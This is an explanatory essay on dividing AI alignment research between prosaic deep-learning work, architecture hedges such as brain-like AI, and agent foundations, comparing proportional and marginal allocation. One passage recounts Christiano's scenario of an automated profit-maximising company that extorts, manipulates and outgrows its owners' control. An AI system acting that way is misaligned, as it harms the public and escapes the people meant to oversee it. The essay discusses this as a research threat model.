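# Dividing alignment research across paradigms by marginal value or by probability

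## What is being divided, and the two rules for dividing it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of their work concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so they have to make assumptions about how those systems will work. Most assume deep learning, the method behind today's language models, in which a computer adjusts the weights of a large neural network, often billions of numbers, until the network's outputs score well in training. A small minority prepares for systems that work on other principles, or looks for results that would hold for any system.

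How many people and how much money each group should get is a practical question. Suppose a funder has one grant left. One applicant wants to study the inner workings of language models, which many people already do. Another wants to work on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, where she would have few colleagues, and the funder thinks it rather unlikely that advanced AI will take that form. The funder has to decide whether to count the low probability against her or to favour her because so few others do the work. A graduate student choosing a field faces a harder version of this problem, because hardly anyone can split a career between fields the way a funder can split a budget.

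### The kinds of research

Prosaic alignment is research on aligning advanced AI built with known methods, today mainly deep learning, and without any new theory of intelligence. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. A researcher feeds a language model thousands of true and false statements and records the activity of its artificial neurons as it processes each one. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only that activity. If the probe works on new statements, it may help catch a model whose answers contradict its internal state. This work depends heavily on the machine, because the researcher must be able to read its activity and the probe is fitted to the network that supplied the data. If an AI ran on very different hardware, or had no comparable layers of neurons, she might be able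 to reuse little of the work.

An architecture hedge is alignment research that pays off mainly if developers build advanced AI in some way other than today's deep learning. One example is research on the safety of brain-like AI, in which engineers write programs with the same main ingredients as human intelligence, whether they copy those ingredients from neuroscience or discover them independently. The machine learns a model of the world, and a largely built-in system of drives rewards some outcomes and penalises others. Safety researchers ask which drives would make such a machine care about people, and how anyone could check, given that its world-model might hold millions of unlabelled concepts.

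Whether that work counts as a hedge depends on whose odds one uses. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, to come from brain-like AI rather than language models, so for him that work is the main bet. He guesses that more than 95% of the people in alignment, safety and AI governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

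Method-independent research is alignment theory meant to hold whatever architecture developers use. The usual example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a programme of such work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, focusing on problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. One problem builds on an idealised learner that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, which receives one bit at a time from its environment, predicts the next, and favours simple explanations of what it has seen. Solomonoff's learner sits outside the world it predicts, so Soares and Fallenstein asked what ideal learning would mean for a real machine, whose hardware is part of that world.

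The question does not mention neural networks. Computer chess was the model for this sort of progress. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but his description gives programmers the concepts they need to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

Each of these is a paradigm, a line of alignment research defined by the kind of AI system it assumes, though method-independent research fits the word awkwardly because it tries to assume no particular kind. When dividing money and people, it would be a mistake to group brain-like AI and agent foundations together as "not deep learning". Research on brain-like AI is a hedge that depends on which architecture developers use. If they reach superintelligence with language models, most of that research will be wasted, however good it was. Agent foundations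 seeks a general theory of agents, which is meant to be useful in either case.

Other fields have produced theories with that reach. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field to the theory of computation. That theory does not depend on what a computer is made of, so once mathematicians had the right definition, they could keep proving results without checking them against machines. *How theory can help AI safety* gives Shannon's theory of information as another example. Because any medium of communication can be reduced to a bit rate, engineers did not need separate lines for text, sound and video.

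Theory that is meant to be useful in every case may still fail to be. One commenter on Altair's post objected that theories which supposedly apply to any architecture, algorithm or training data are likely to fit the first really powerful systems badly, and that computation may have been an exception in being so easy to formalize. Another replied that Turing machines and information theory also began as reasoning from first principles, and that most experiments end up forgotten too. The exchange does not settle how often such theory succeeds. Unlike a hedge, which fails if engineers elsewhere build something else, a theory fails if it has no useful consequences for whatever they build. A funder who puts brain-like AI at 20% therefore cannot use that figure for agent foundations. She needs the chance that the theory will apply, which could be higher or lower.

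### Average and marginal value

The average value of effort in a field is the field's total output divided by the number of researchers in it. The marginal value is what one more researcher would add. If a prosaic field of 100 researchers produces 500 useful results and a hedge field of 10 produces 30, the average is 5 results per researcher in the prosaic field and 3 in the hedge field. But the 101st prosaic researcher might add only 1 result, because others have taken the best projects, while the eleventh hedge researcher might add 2. In that case, anyone who went by averages would send a newcomer to the prosaic field, where she would produce half as much as in the hedge field.

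That comparison leaves out probability. Suppose deep learning has an 80% chance of being the right architecture, the hedge's architecture has a 20% chance, and results for the wrong architecture are worthless. The newcomer's expected contribution is then 0.8 useful results in the prosaic field and 0.4 in the hedge, so she contributes more in the prosaic field even though it is more crowded. With these returns, she would do better in the hedge only if its architecture had a probability above one in three.

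Marginal value usually falls as a field grows because people take the best opportunities first. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats the value of an extra person as the product of three factors. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve; alignment researchers more often speak of tractability, the progress that a given proportional increase in effort produces. Neglectedness is how little effort the field already receives. Suppose doubling the effort would solve 10% of a problem. Someone who joins 50 others raises the effort by 2% and can expect to solve roughly 0.2% of the problem, while someone who joins 500 raises it by 0.2% and can expect to solve roughly 0.02%.

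80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* turns this into the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives the example of alignment research, where the first $10 million probably does more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. A field's return curve plots the value produced against the effort spent, and its slope is the marginal value.

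### The two rules

Proportional allocation gives each paradigm a share of total effort in proportion to its probability, usually multiplied by tractability. With 100 researchers and odds of 80 to 20, prosaic alignment gets 80 people and the hedge gets 20. If the same percentage increase in effort produces only half as much progress on the hedge, the weights become 80 and 10, and the split is about 89 people to 11.

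Under marginal allocation, each new unit of effort, such as a researcher or a grant, goes to the paradigm where it adds the most value, until the last unit adds the same value in every paradigm.

Proportional allocation is a rule for dividing the whole stock of effort, so using it to make a decision requires counting who is already working where. Marginal allocation is a rule for placing the next unit, and it describes a finished division only as the point at which nobody can gain by moving. People who hold different rules can therefore agree on every actual grant. Suppose the rule of thumb about ten times the resources holds exactly and both paradigms are equally tractable. The value of the next researcher is then proportional to the paradigm's probability divided by the number of people already in it. The table shows this value for three ways of dividing 100 researchers at odds of 80 to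 20, with probabilities in percentage points.

| Researchers now (prosaic / hedge) | Value of the next prosaic researcher | Value of the next hedge researcher | Where both rules send the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.84 | 4.0 | Hedge |
| 80 / 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| 60 / 40 | 1.33 | 0.5 | Prosaic |

At a split of 95 to 5, a proportional allocator would find the hedge 15 people short, and a marginal allocator would find that the next person is worth nearly five times as much on the hedge. With returns of this kind, neither rule supports backing the likelier architecture at every decision, which would make a lopsided field more lopsided with each grant.

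Whether the two rules agree depends on the shape of the return curves. If every researcher added as much as the first, marginal allocation would assign all 100 to prosaic alignment, since a result there is four times as likely to matter. Proportional allocation would still assign 20 to the hedge.

The two rules also treat method-independent research differently. The probabilities of the architectures add up to 100%, so dividing research in proportion to them leaves nothing for theory that belongs to no architecture, unless someone first sets aside a share on other grounds. Someone dividing by marginal value can treat theory like any other research and estimate what the next theorist would add, although a good estimate may be very hard to get.

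The two rules can be used together. In the "portfolio approach" that 80,000 Hours recommends, a community lists its best opportunities and works out the ideal division of people among them. Each member then does whatever moves the community towards that division at the margin.

### Where the disagreement lies

Since the two rules can give the same answer, much of the dispute is about their inputs, starting with the return curves. Broad fields usually have diminishing returns, but 80,000 Hours says returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and some hedges may well be that small. The sixth person to join a field might have many untouched problems to choose from, but she might also have nobody able to check her work.

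People also disagree about what crowding shows. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, complains that talent and money concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas" while most directions go unexplored. But a field can be empty because many people looked at it and left. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only where others neglect the area for bad reasons, and *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* finds neglect a weak guide where the other actors share one's values, are well informed and behave fairly rationally. That caveat matters more within alignment than between causes such as global health and animal welfare, because the people who pass over an alignment research direction mostly want the same outcome as the people working on it.

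The division also depends on the probability of another architecture, on which Byrnes and the majority he describes differ widely, and on carry-over, the fraction of work done for one architecture that remains useful if another arrives. Defenders of a large prosaic share have argued since 2016 that whatever developers build will probably share important problems with deep learning. Carry-over can reverse the verdict on where the next researcher adds more value. In the 95 to 5 case, if half of all prosaic work would still be useful under the hedge's architecture, the hedge's five researchers have the equivalent of about 47 more working with them. The value of the next one then drops from 4.0 to about 0.4, below that of the next prosaic researcher.

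The answer also depends on who is deciding. A funder with a hundred grants can aim to give 80 to prosaic alignment and 20 to the hedge. A single researcher can't match that split on her own, so at most she can go where the community is short of people. 80,000 Hours stresses that she must also allow for how others respond, because if her arrival leads another newcomer to go elsewhere, the hedge has no more researchers than it would have had without her.

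She should also consider her comparative advantage, which is how much better she is at one kind of work than the other, compared with other people. How much weight she should give it depends on how far the field is from balance. At 80 to 20 in the table, one more person adds the same value on either side, so even a slight advantage in one kind of work should decide her choice. At 95 to 5, with no carry-over, she would have to be almost five times as productive in prosaic alignment as in the hedge for her skill to outweigh the shortage of people working on the hedge.

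## The case for following probability and tractability

People who want most alignment researchers to work on deep learning usually start from reasons to think that developers will build advanced AI this way and that researchers can make progress on it now, rather than from a rule for allocating researchers. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that reproduces human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, and he concluded that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

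### Christiano's argument

Christiano expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Profit is easy to score, unlike human wishes. He imagined an automated company, trained to maximise profit, that makes cheaper goods than its human rivals and is better at lobbying, extortion and manipulation. Its shareholders might benefit while they controlled the hardware and the scoring. Once such companies became more powerful than their owners and the police, nobody would have a ready way to make them act on anyone's wishes. Developers could agree to keep their systems weak, but each could gain by cheating.

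He argued that researchers could work on this problem nearly as well in 2016 as they could with the finished system. If current methods can lead to AGI without new ideas, researchers only have details left to learn, such as the exact network architecture or optimisation method, and the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on those details. Nobody yet knew how to write code for those proposals. He thought that having the real system might let researchers work several times faster, but that they would still lack the main ideas.

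In November 2016, before the first GPT language model, Christiano put the chance that developers would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He supported this by suggesting that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10 to 20% on the methods that Christiano called prosaic. The 10% is an old estimate, and he offered it only as a floor, so it is not a sound basis for dividing researchers today.

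Under proportional allocation, a chance of a little over 10% would not make prosaic alignment the largest field. Christiano needed his other points to reach that conclusion, and two of them work as multipliers. First, he expected that even if AGI required a new idea, its developers would use many of the same techniques, so researchers would still have to deal with the problems those techniques cause. Second, he guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AGI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because returns diminish and an early AGI leaves time for fewer hours in total. He also thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic.

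Some invented numbers show how much timing can matter. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that an early AGI would be prosaic with 50% probability and a late one with 10%. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 18%. If each hour of work counts ten times as much when AGI comes early, the early prosaic case has a weight of 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, the late prosaic case has 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the total across all cases is 2.8. Prosaic AGI then has about 39% of the total weight, more than double its probability. Someone who divides research in proportion to probability and accepts the timing argument should use the 39%.

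Finally, Christiano responded to researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would first require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He argued that a claim of impossibility has to cover every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of, and that no argument he knew of came close to doing that. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would itself be valuable, because it might persuade AI developers to change their methods or to coordinate. This second reply is weaker than the first, because if impossibility is as hard to establish as he said, researchers who failed would more likely have a long list of broken proposals than evidence strong enough to change anyone's plans.

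### What it would be worth to know the details in advance

Much of the alignment work done early may turn out to fit the wrong system. In defending early work on prosaic AGI, Christiano put a limit on how much this matters. Even if every possible value of some unknown detail called for a completely different approach to alignment, he wrote, knowing the detail in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely value. He thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, which leave few possibilities. The same arithmetic applies to the choice between deep learning and something else.

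A reader of the essay thought Christiano had it backwards and that p should be the probability of the *least* likely possibility. The two were picturing different situations. Suppose one architecture has a 90% chance and another has a 10% chance, and work for the wrong one is worthless.

The reader imagined a field that divides its effort among architectures in proportion to their probability. If an architecture with probability p arrives, a fraction p of the work was useful. Had everyone known in advance, all of it would have been useful, which is 1/p times as much. This factor grows as p falls, from about 1.1 for a 90% architecture to 10 for a 10% one.

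Christiano answered that he meant the first marginal unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility. If one architecture is 90% likely, an hour spent on it yields 0.9 useful hours in expectation. Knowing the right architecture in advance would raise that to one hour, a gain of about 11%. He granted that someone unlucky might have far less impact than if she had known what to work on. In the 10% case, all her work would be wasted. The gain from knowing in advance is also small only when one possibility is much more likely than the rest. With ten equally likely architectures, waiting until the answer is known could make an hour of work up to ten times as valuable.

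The reader then asked whether this meant everyone would work on the most likely possibility. He agreed that one person does better by concentrating, but he thought a group would cover several of the more likely approaches to reduce its risk. The table shows how much a group of 100 loses by doing so if every researcher adds as much as the first.

| Researchers (90% case / 10% case) | Useful if the 90% case comes true | Useful if the 10% case comes true | Expected useful researchers |
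|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each person who moves to the unlikely case takes away 0.9 expected units of work and adds 0.1, so with constant returns all 100 should work on the likeliest case. The 90 to 10 split guarantees some useful work, but a group that cares only about its expected output would not give up eight expected units for that guarantee. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving*, a post about charity, makes the same argument. A small donor hardly changes a charity's returns, so if she wants to do the most expected good, she should give everything to the best one. Risk aversion makes sense for an investor, but spreading her donations to reduce risk would mostly just make her feel better.

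Probability therefore tells a group which case to favour, and it takes some further premise to get from there to a proportional split.

### Returns that fall at the right rate

The argument usually assumes diminishing returns. *Concave and convex altruism* explains that these often make it best to spread resources over several options. But diminishing returns are compatible with many splits. The best shares equal the probabilities only if the return curves have a particular shape, and a commenter on *Defusing AGI Danger* proposed one such shape.

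The post describes two ways of doing safety research. A researcher can describe how AGI might go well and work backwards to what she should do now, or she can take a specific story in which AGI goes badly and try to prevent one of its steps. The second way suits people who think AGI will go fairly well by default. Blocking one path to disaster does little to reassure someone who expects disaster by default. One reader suggested that researchers split their effort between the two according to how likely they find each picture, for instance 80 to 20.

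The post's author disagreed, and thought that someone who puts 80% on disaster by default should probably give all their effort to that case. The author compared this to guessing random digits, 80% of which are ones. Always guessing "one" gives the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing "one" in only 80% of cases.

In the guessing game, though, the hundredth guess of "one" is worth as much as the first. The commenter replied that research has diminishing returns, and suggested a model in which every doubling of the hours spent on a strategy adds the same amount of value. Value then grows with the logarithm of the hours, and the best division of hours matches the probabilities, at 80 to 20. The commenter got this answer from an online calculator, and it is correct. Under this model, a field that divides its researchers 95 to 5 would need about 115 of them to do as well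 as 100 divided 80 to 20, and a field that divides them evenly would need about 121.

If returns are logarithmic, allocating by marginal value also produces an 80–20 split. The argument therefore doesn't support proportional allocation when returns follow a different curve.

The post's author ended up with a view close to the commenter's. A person should spend all her time on the 80% project, given what she knows now. But the 80% figure is probably not robust, returns diminish, and other projects yield more information, so she might expect to spend about 80% of her time on that project over the whole period.

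The commenter then suggested that, more generally, perhaps people should give each project a share equal to the probability that it is the best, provided that returns fall logarithmically at about the same rate everywhere and the best project is likely to be several times better than the next. The second condition resembles what Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive altruism*, call the Heavy Tail Hypothesis, the claim that the best causes and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. They argue that the reasons people give for this hypothesis also suggest a second tail of interventions that do great harm. The commenter's rule does not account for those interventions.

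The general rule is also wrong because it ignores how much a success would be worth. Suppose project A has a 10% chance of producing one unit of value and project B has a 1% chance of producing ten. The two will rarely both succeed, so A is about ten times as likely to turn out the best, and the rule gives it 91% of the money. But the two have the same expected value, and if extra money raises that value along the same logarithmic curve for both, the best division is half and half. Shares of alignment research should therefore equal the probabilities of the architectures only if success matters equally under each of them. If alignment work would make twice as much difference to how brain-like AI turns out as to how language models do, work on brain-like AI should get twice the weight its probability suggests.

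### Fairness between views

A funder might also split her money because she thinks every view she finds credible deserves a share. Philosophers have developed this idea for moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who intends to give away her fortune. According to one theory, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and according to another, she should support soup kitchens in her home town. They find it intuitive that Jane should do some of each. They use the name Proportionality for the view that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

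Splitting in proportion to probability does not maximise expected value. Suppose Jane has $100 and is 60% confident in the first theory, which favours deworming, and that each dollar does one unit of good according to the theory that favours it and none according to the other. If she gives everything to deworming, the expected good is 60 units. If she splits the money 60 to 40, the expected good is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 units. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that a maximiser would split in proportion only by coincidence, for instance where returns happen to diminish at exactly the right rate. Returns on the logarithmic curve diminish at that rate.

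They accept the loss because they doubt that Jane can calculate an expected value at all. There may be no common unit for comparing what deworming is worth on one moral theory with what a soup kitchen is worth on another. They contrast this with a casino, where every outcome is in dollars. They would also rather look for the best compromise between the theories than the best gamble.

Uncertainty about architecture is much closer to the casino case. Byrnes and the majority he describes disagree about what developers will build, but they could largely agree on how bad it would be to lose control of it. A funder can therefore compare the prosaic work and the hedge by the same measure, and if she splits her budget to be fair, she will usually give up some expected safety. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty do get mixed. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation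 of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which divided money among "worldviews" that combined moral positions with factual ones.

The philosophers' full theory goes beyond fixed shares and could make room for research that belongs to no architecture. They treat each moral theory as a trader who owns a share of Jane's money and may strike deals with the others. In one case, Jane divides her credence equally between a theory on which she should pay for more births and one on which she should pay for fewer. If she splits her money between them, the two donations cancel out. But both theories also place some value on malaria nets, so the traders would agree to spend all the money on those.

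Prosaic researchers and brain-like AI researchers could make a similar deal. Suppose each group controls half of a budget, sees no value in the other's work, and values a dollar spent on agent foundations at 60% of a dollar spent on its own work. If each group funds its own work, it gets half a budget's worth of what it wants. If they pool the money and fund agent foundations, each gets the equivalent of 60% of the budget. The deal fails if either group values agent foundations at less than half of its own work, as many prosaic researchers may well do.

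A donor with no moral doubts can also reach a proportional split by averaging. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* proposes working out the best allocation under each plausible model of the world, then averaging the allocations, weighted by each model's probability. A charity with a 5% chance of being the best gets 5% of the money. This makes the split more stable than a strict maximiser's, who moves her whole budget when her confidence slips from 51% to 49%, even though the change may be noise. When a commenter suspected that the resulting split was not optimal, the author agreed that the last step averages instead of maximising and is hard to justify philosophically. Stability may matter a lot in research, where it can take years to train someone. But a maximiser can include the burden of retraining people in her calculation, and she would then stop switching over small changes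 without any averaging.

### Feedback and the tractability of prosaic work

Defenders of prosaic work argue that it is more tractable mainly because it allows feedback. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that researchers who assume current techniques will scale up to AGI can test their proposals on existing AI systems. Christiano thought in 2016 that working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone sure that people's thinking about AI would still change qualitatively at least once.

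Quick tests could greatly improve a researcher's chance of finding an alignment idea that works. Suppose one idea in ten works on present systems, and a three-month experiment can show whether it does. In two and a half years, a researcher can test ten ideas, with a 65% chance that at least one works. A colleague who can't run tests and spends the same time developing one idea has a 10% chance that it works. If half of the ideas that work today would fail on a much more capable system, the chances fall to roughly 40% and 5%. Testing would lose its advantage only if nearly everything that passes today's tests would fail later. Some theorists fear this, because machine-learning researchers often apply fixes until something seems to work, and a superintelligent system would face situations unlike any in its training.

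The argument for feedback is somewhat stronger if no single brilliant insight will solve AI safety. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), none will, and developers will instead need several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses, and a great deal of work on safety infrastructure before and after deployment. If so, a large prosaic field can keep absorbing people, since there will be many layers to build and test, and there is less reason to bet on a theorist who hopes to find the one decisive idea. This is a forecast, however, and someone who expects a different architecture has less reason to accept it.

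Critics of theory also point to its record. One complained that more than a decade of work on provable alignment, the attempt to prove mathematically that an AI will act as intended, had produced little clear progress. The critic attributed the approach's prominence to chance, arguing that the field's founders happened to lean towards abstract thought and that the expectations they set drove away people with other approaches.

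A defender of the theorists called the complaint ludicrous. The defender said that a full solution might be decades away, if one is possible at all, but that theorists had done groundbreaking work and had contributed to all of the questions that prosaic researchers now try to answer. If that is right, counting only finished proofs underrates the theorists, because some of their output has turned up in other people's research. But this is a defence of past work, and a funder deciding whether to pay for one more theorist needs to know whether theorists are still producing useful questions.

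Theorists can also argue that experiments cover too little. *Defusing AGI Danger* compares the situation to that of a programmer who is told that a thousand-line program contains a bug, checks the first ten lines and finds nothing wrong. She should become only slightly more confident in the program. Someone who expects disaster by default sees a successful test on a current model the same way. The post describes much of agent foundations as an attempt to supply parts of a strong argument that a system is safe, and nobody can judge those parts by how many particular dangers they remove.

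Christiano's caution about impossibility also applies to theoretical work. Ten disappointing years are weak evidence that nobody can ever prove an AI safe. They are better evidence about how much the next few researchers will achieve, which is what tractability measures. On present evidence, the feedback argument justifies rating prosaic work as more tractable, but how much more depends on how well today's results will hold for stronger systems.

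People who hold this view can still care about where others are already working. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, includes both neglectedness and tractability among his reasons for working on AI safety at all. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano expected to direct his own funding to topics outside the typical research paradigms of machine learning or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. Such topics could easily concern deep learning, so this doesn't mean he favored other architectures. But he evidently saw no conflict between wanting prosaic alignment to be the largest part of the field and spending his next dollar on work that the usual funders might pass over.

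## The case for sending the next researcher where few work

People who would send the next researcher to a small field often agree that deep learning is the most likely route to advanced AI, but they think a large difference in crowding can outweigh a moderate difference in probability. Their argument starts with arithmetic that 80,000 Hours uses to compare world problems, but it also depends on an assumption about how effort turns into progress.

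### The three factors and their units

*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the weight that 80,000 Hours gives to neglectedness, writes out the three factors with their units (importance is another name for scale):

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

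Multiplying the three factors together cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person. In alignment, the importance of work on an architecture depends partly on how likely developers are to use it. Suppose that solving alignment for the architecture they use is worth 1,000 units, that one architecture has an 80% chance of being used and another has a 20% chance, and that doubling the number of researchers on either would solve 10% of its alignment problem.

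| Factor | Prosaic alignment, 95 researchers | Hedge, 5 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (units of good per 1% solved) | 8 | 2 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more researchers) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness (% more researchers per extra person) | 1.05 | 20 |
| Good done per extra person | 0.84 | 4.0 |

The hedge ranks higher because one more person enlarges it by a fifth. But the identity is true by definition, so it can't show on its own that small fields are better. If every researcher contributed the same amount regardless of the field's size, doubling the hedge would add five people's work and doubling prosaic alignment would add 95 people's. The hedge would then be 19 times less tractable, exactly cancelling its advantage in neglectedness. The argument therefore depends on the claim that doubling a small field solves about as much of its problem as doubling a large one.

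### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Global Priorities Project, gave a reason to believe this in a 2014 series of posts that he collected in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*. He considered problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, he suggested that a problem is of this kind if no tenfold range seems more than 30% likely to contain its true difficulty.

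In his model, researchers solve a problem all at once, when their total effort reaches that problem's threshold. Since they don't know where the threshold is, he spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude of effort.

Take a problem that might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range covers four factors of ten, so each gets a 25% chance. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years costs 90 and buys a 25% chance of success, while going from 100 to 1,000 costs 900 and buys the same. In general, if the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

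ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve, which is the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds, is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). Here it falls from about 0.11% per researcher-year at 100 to 0.011% at 1,000.

Those estimates apply before anyone starts work. Once researchers have spent z without success, they know the threshold is higher than z, and the chance that the next unit succeeds becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). In the example, this is about 0.14% at 100 researcher-years and 0.022% at 1,000, so the less explored problem is roughly seven times as promising instead of ten. Under another model Cotton-Barratt considered, which assumes almost no knowledge of the problem's scale, the ratio stays at exactly ten.

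The model fails when people know more than it assumes. If a project includes a predictable task that takes 1,000 units of effort, the first few hundred units cannot complete it. An architecture hedge could be like this if researchers had to spend several years building tools before they could test any idea. Cotton-Barratt noted that an extra $100 will not solve fusion today, but he thought this mattered less than it seems to, because money spent now can still bring forward a solution years away.

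In a later post, Cotton-Barratt used the chance of success to estimate the value of additional effort. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the next unit of effort is worth about kB/z. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness, and k to tractability. In his model, k equals p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. He had not set out to derive the three-factor framework, and he took the match as some evidence that it was sound.

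For quick estimates, he used current annual spending in place of the total spent so far. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

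For alignment, z should measure the total effort a field will have received by the time developers deploy dangerously capable systems. A fusion reactor is useful whenever it arrives, but alignment research has to be ready before that deployment, so an extra researcher-year makes the difference only if it carries the field past the threshold in time. Small fields can grow quickly once their architecture begins to look promising. If prosaic alignment would end up with 2,000 researcher-years and the hedge with 500, prosaic alignment is only four times as crowded by this measure, even if it has 19 times as many people today. At odds of 80 to 20, the next researcher would then be equally valuable in either field. 80,000 Hours likewise advises people to consider where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

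### From one problem to a whole field

Alignment is a collection of problems, and some of them will turn out to be easy. Cotton-Barratt argued that such a field should show roughly logarithmic returns, both in what people expect beforehand and in what it actually produces, and he called this the law of logarithmic returns.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10, and ten that take 100. The easy batch takes 10 researcher-years in total, the next takes 100, and the hardest takes 1,000. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, each batch produces about the same benefit for ten times the effort of the one before. The argument also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, since one such discovery would produce a sudden jump in total benefit.

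Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on everything at once. He used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. On a logarithmic curve, the marginal value would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, but in his model it fell by a factor of only 1.4. Once most of the problems are solved, all the effort goes into the few that remain. He suspected this was an artefact of the model, because real fields tend to find more questions as they grow.

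In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) also looked for the pattern in data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research progress and how production costs fall with experience. According to Scannell, in work published by the OECD, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce that decline if spending grew by about 8% a year while the number of new drugs each year stayed the same. Stricter regulation could also produce a decline, so the figures are better evidence that returns diminish than that they follow a logarithm.

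Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) applied the law to medical research as a whole. It estimated annual resources equivalent to $600 billion and an immediate benefit of about 2 million years of healthy life. Other researchers would eventually make the same discoveries, so the benefit of making them now fades as the field grows. With growth of 3% a year, the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's, which implies a cost of roughly $8,500 per year of healthy life. The 90% range was $2,000 to $36,000, not counting uncertainty about the model itself. The top of that range is 18 times the bottom, about the same as the ratio in crowding between a field of 95 and a field of 5.

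Some funders already rely on the law. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns to its grants by default, though it has modelled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell as falling more slowly. The main worry for architecture hedges is that Cotton-Barratt expected the law to be least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and a hedge with five researchers is at the beginning.

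### How much tractability can vary

A small field could still be a poor choice if its problems are much harder. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that such differences are limited. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources, to reach the same chance. The post considers most solvable problems easier than this. For example, it puts humanity's chance of starting a Mars colony with 1,000 times the resources well above 10%. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find such a problem that is also important and neglected.

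This gives a total range of about 100. On 80,000 Hours' scales, importance varies by eight orders of magnitude and neglectedness by six. Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar conclusion from his formula. When a problem could be anywhere from easy to extremely hard, its difficulty enters the formula as a logarithm, which seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

For alignment, a hundredfold range in tractability is more than enough to cancel the hedge's nearly fivefold advantage in the 95 to 5 example, which would disappear if the hedge were five times less tractable. 80,000 Hours uses a scoring system in which two points represent a factor of ten, and it treats a difference of three points or less as a close call. The hedge leads by about 1.4 points, so it falls within that range. With 1,000 prosaic researchers and five on the hedge, the next person would be worth 50 times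 as much on the hedge, a lead of 3.4 points, so the argument is much stronger if the real imbalance is that large.

The post also lists exceptions. Returns may not be logarithmic, the problem may be impossible, or nobody may have a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave the lack of a plan as the reason for not working on teleportation at Bell Labs, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. In the comments, one reader said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to attack the core of the alignment problem. If that is right, the same reason may apply to agent foundations, at least until somebody has a better idea.

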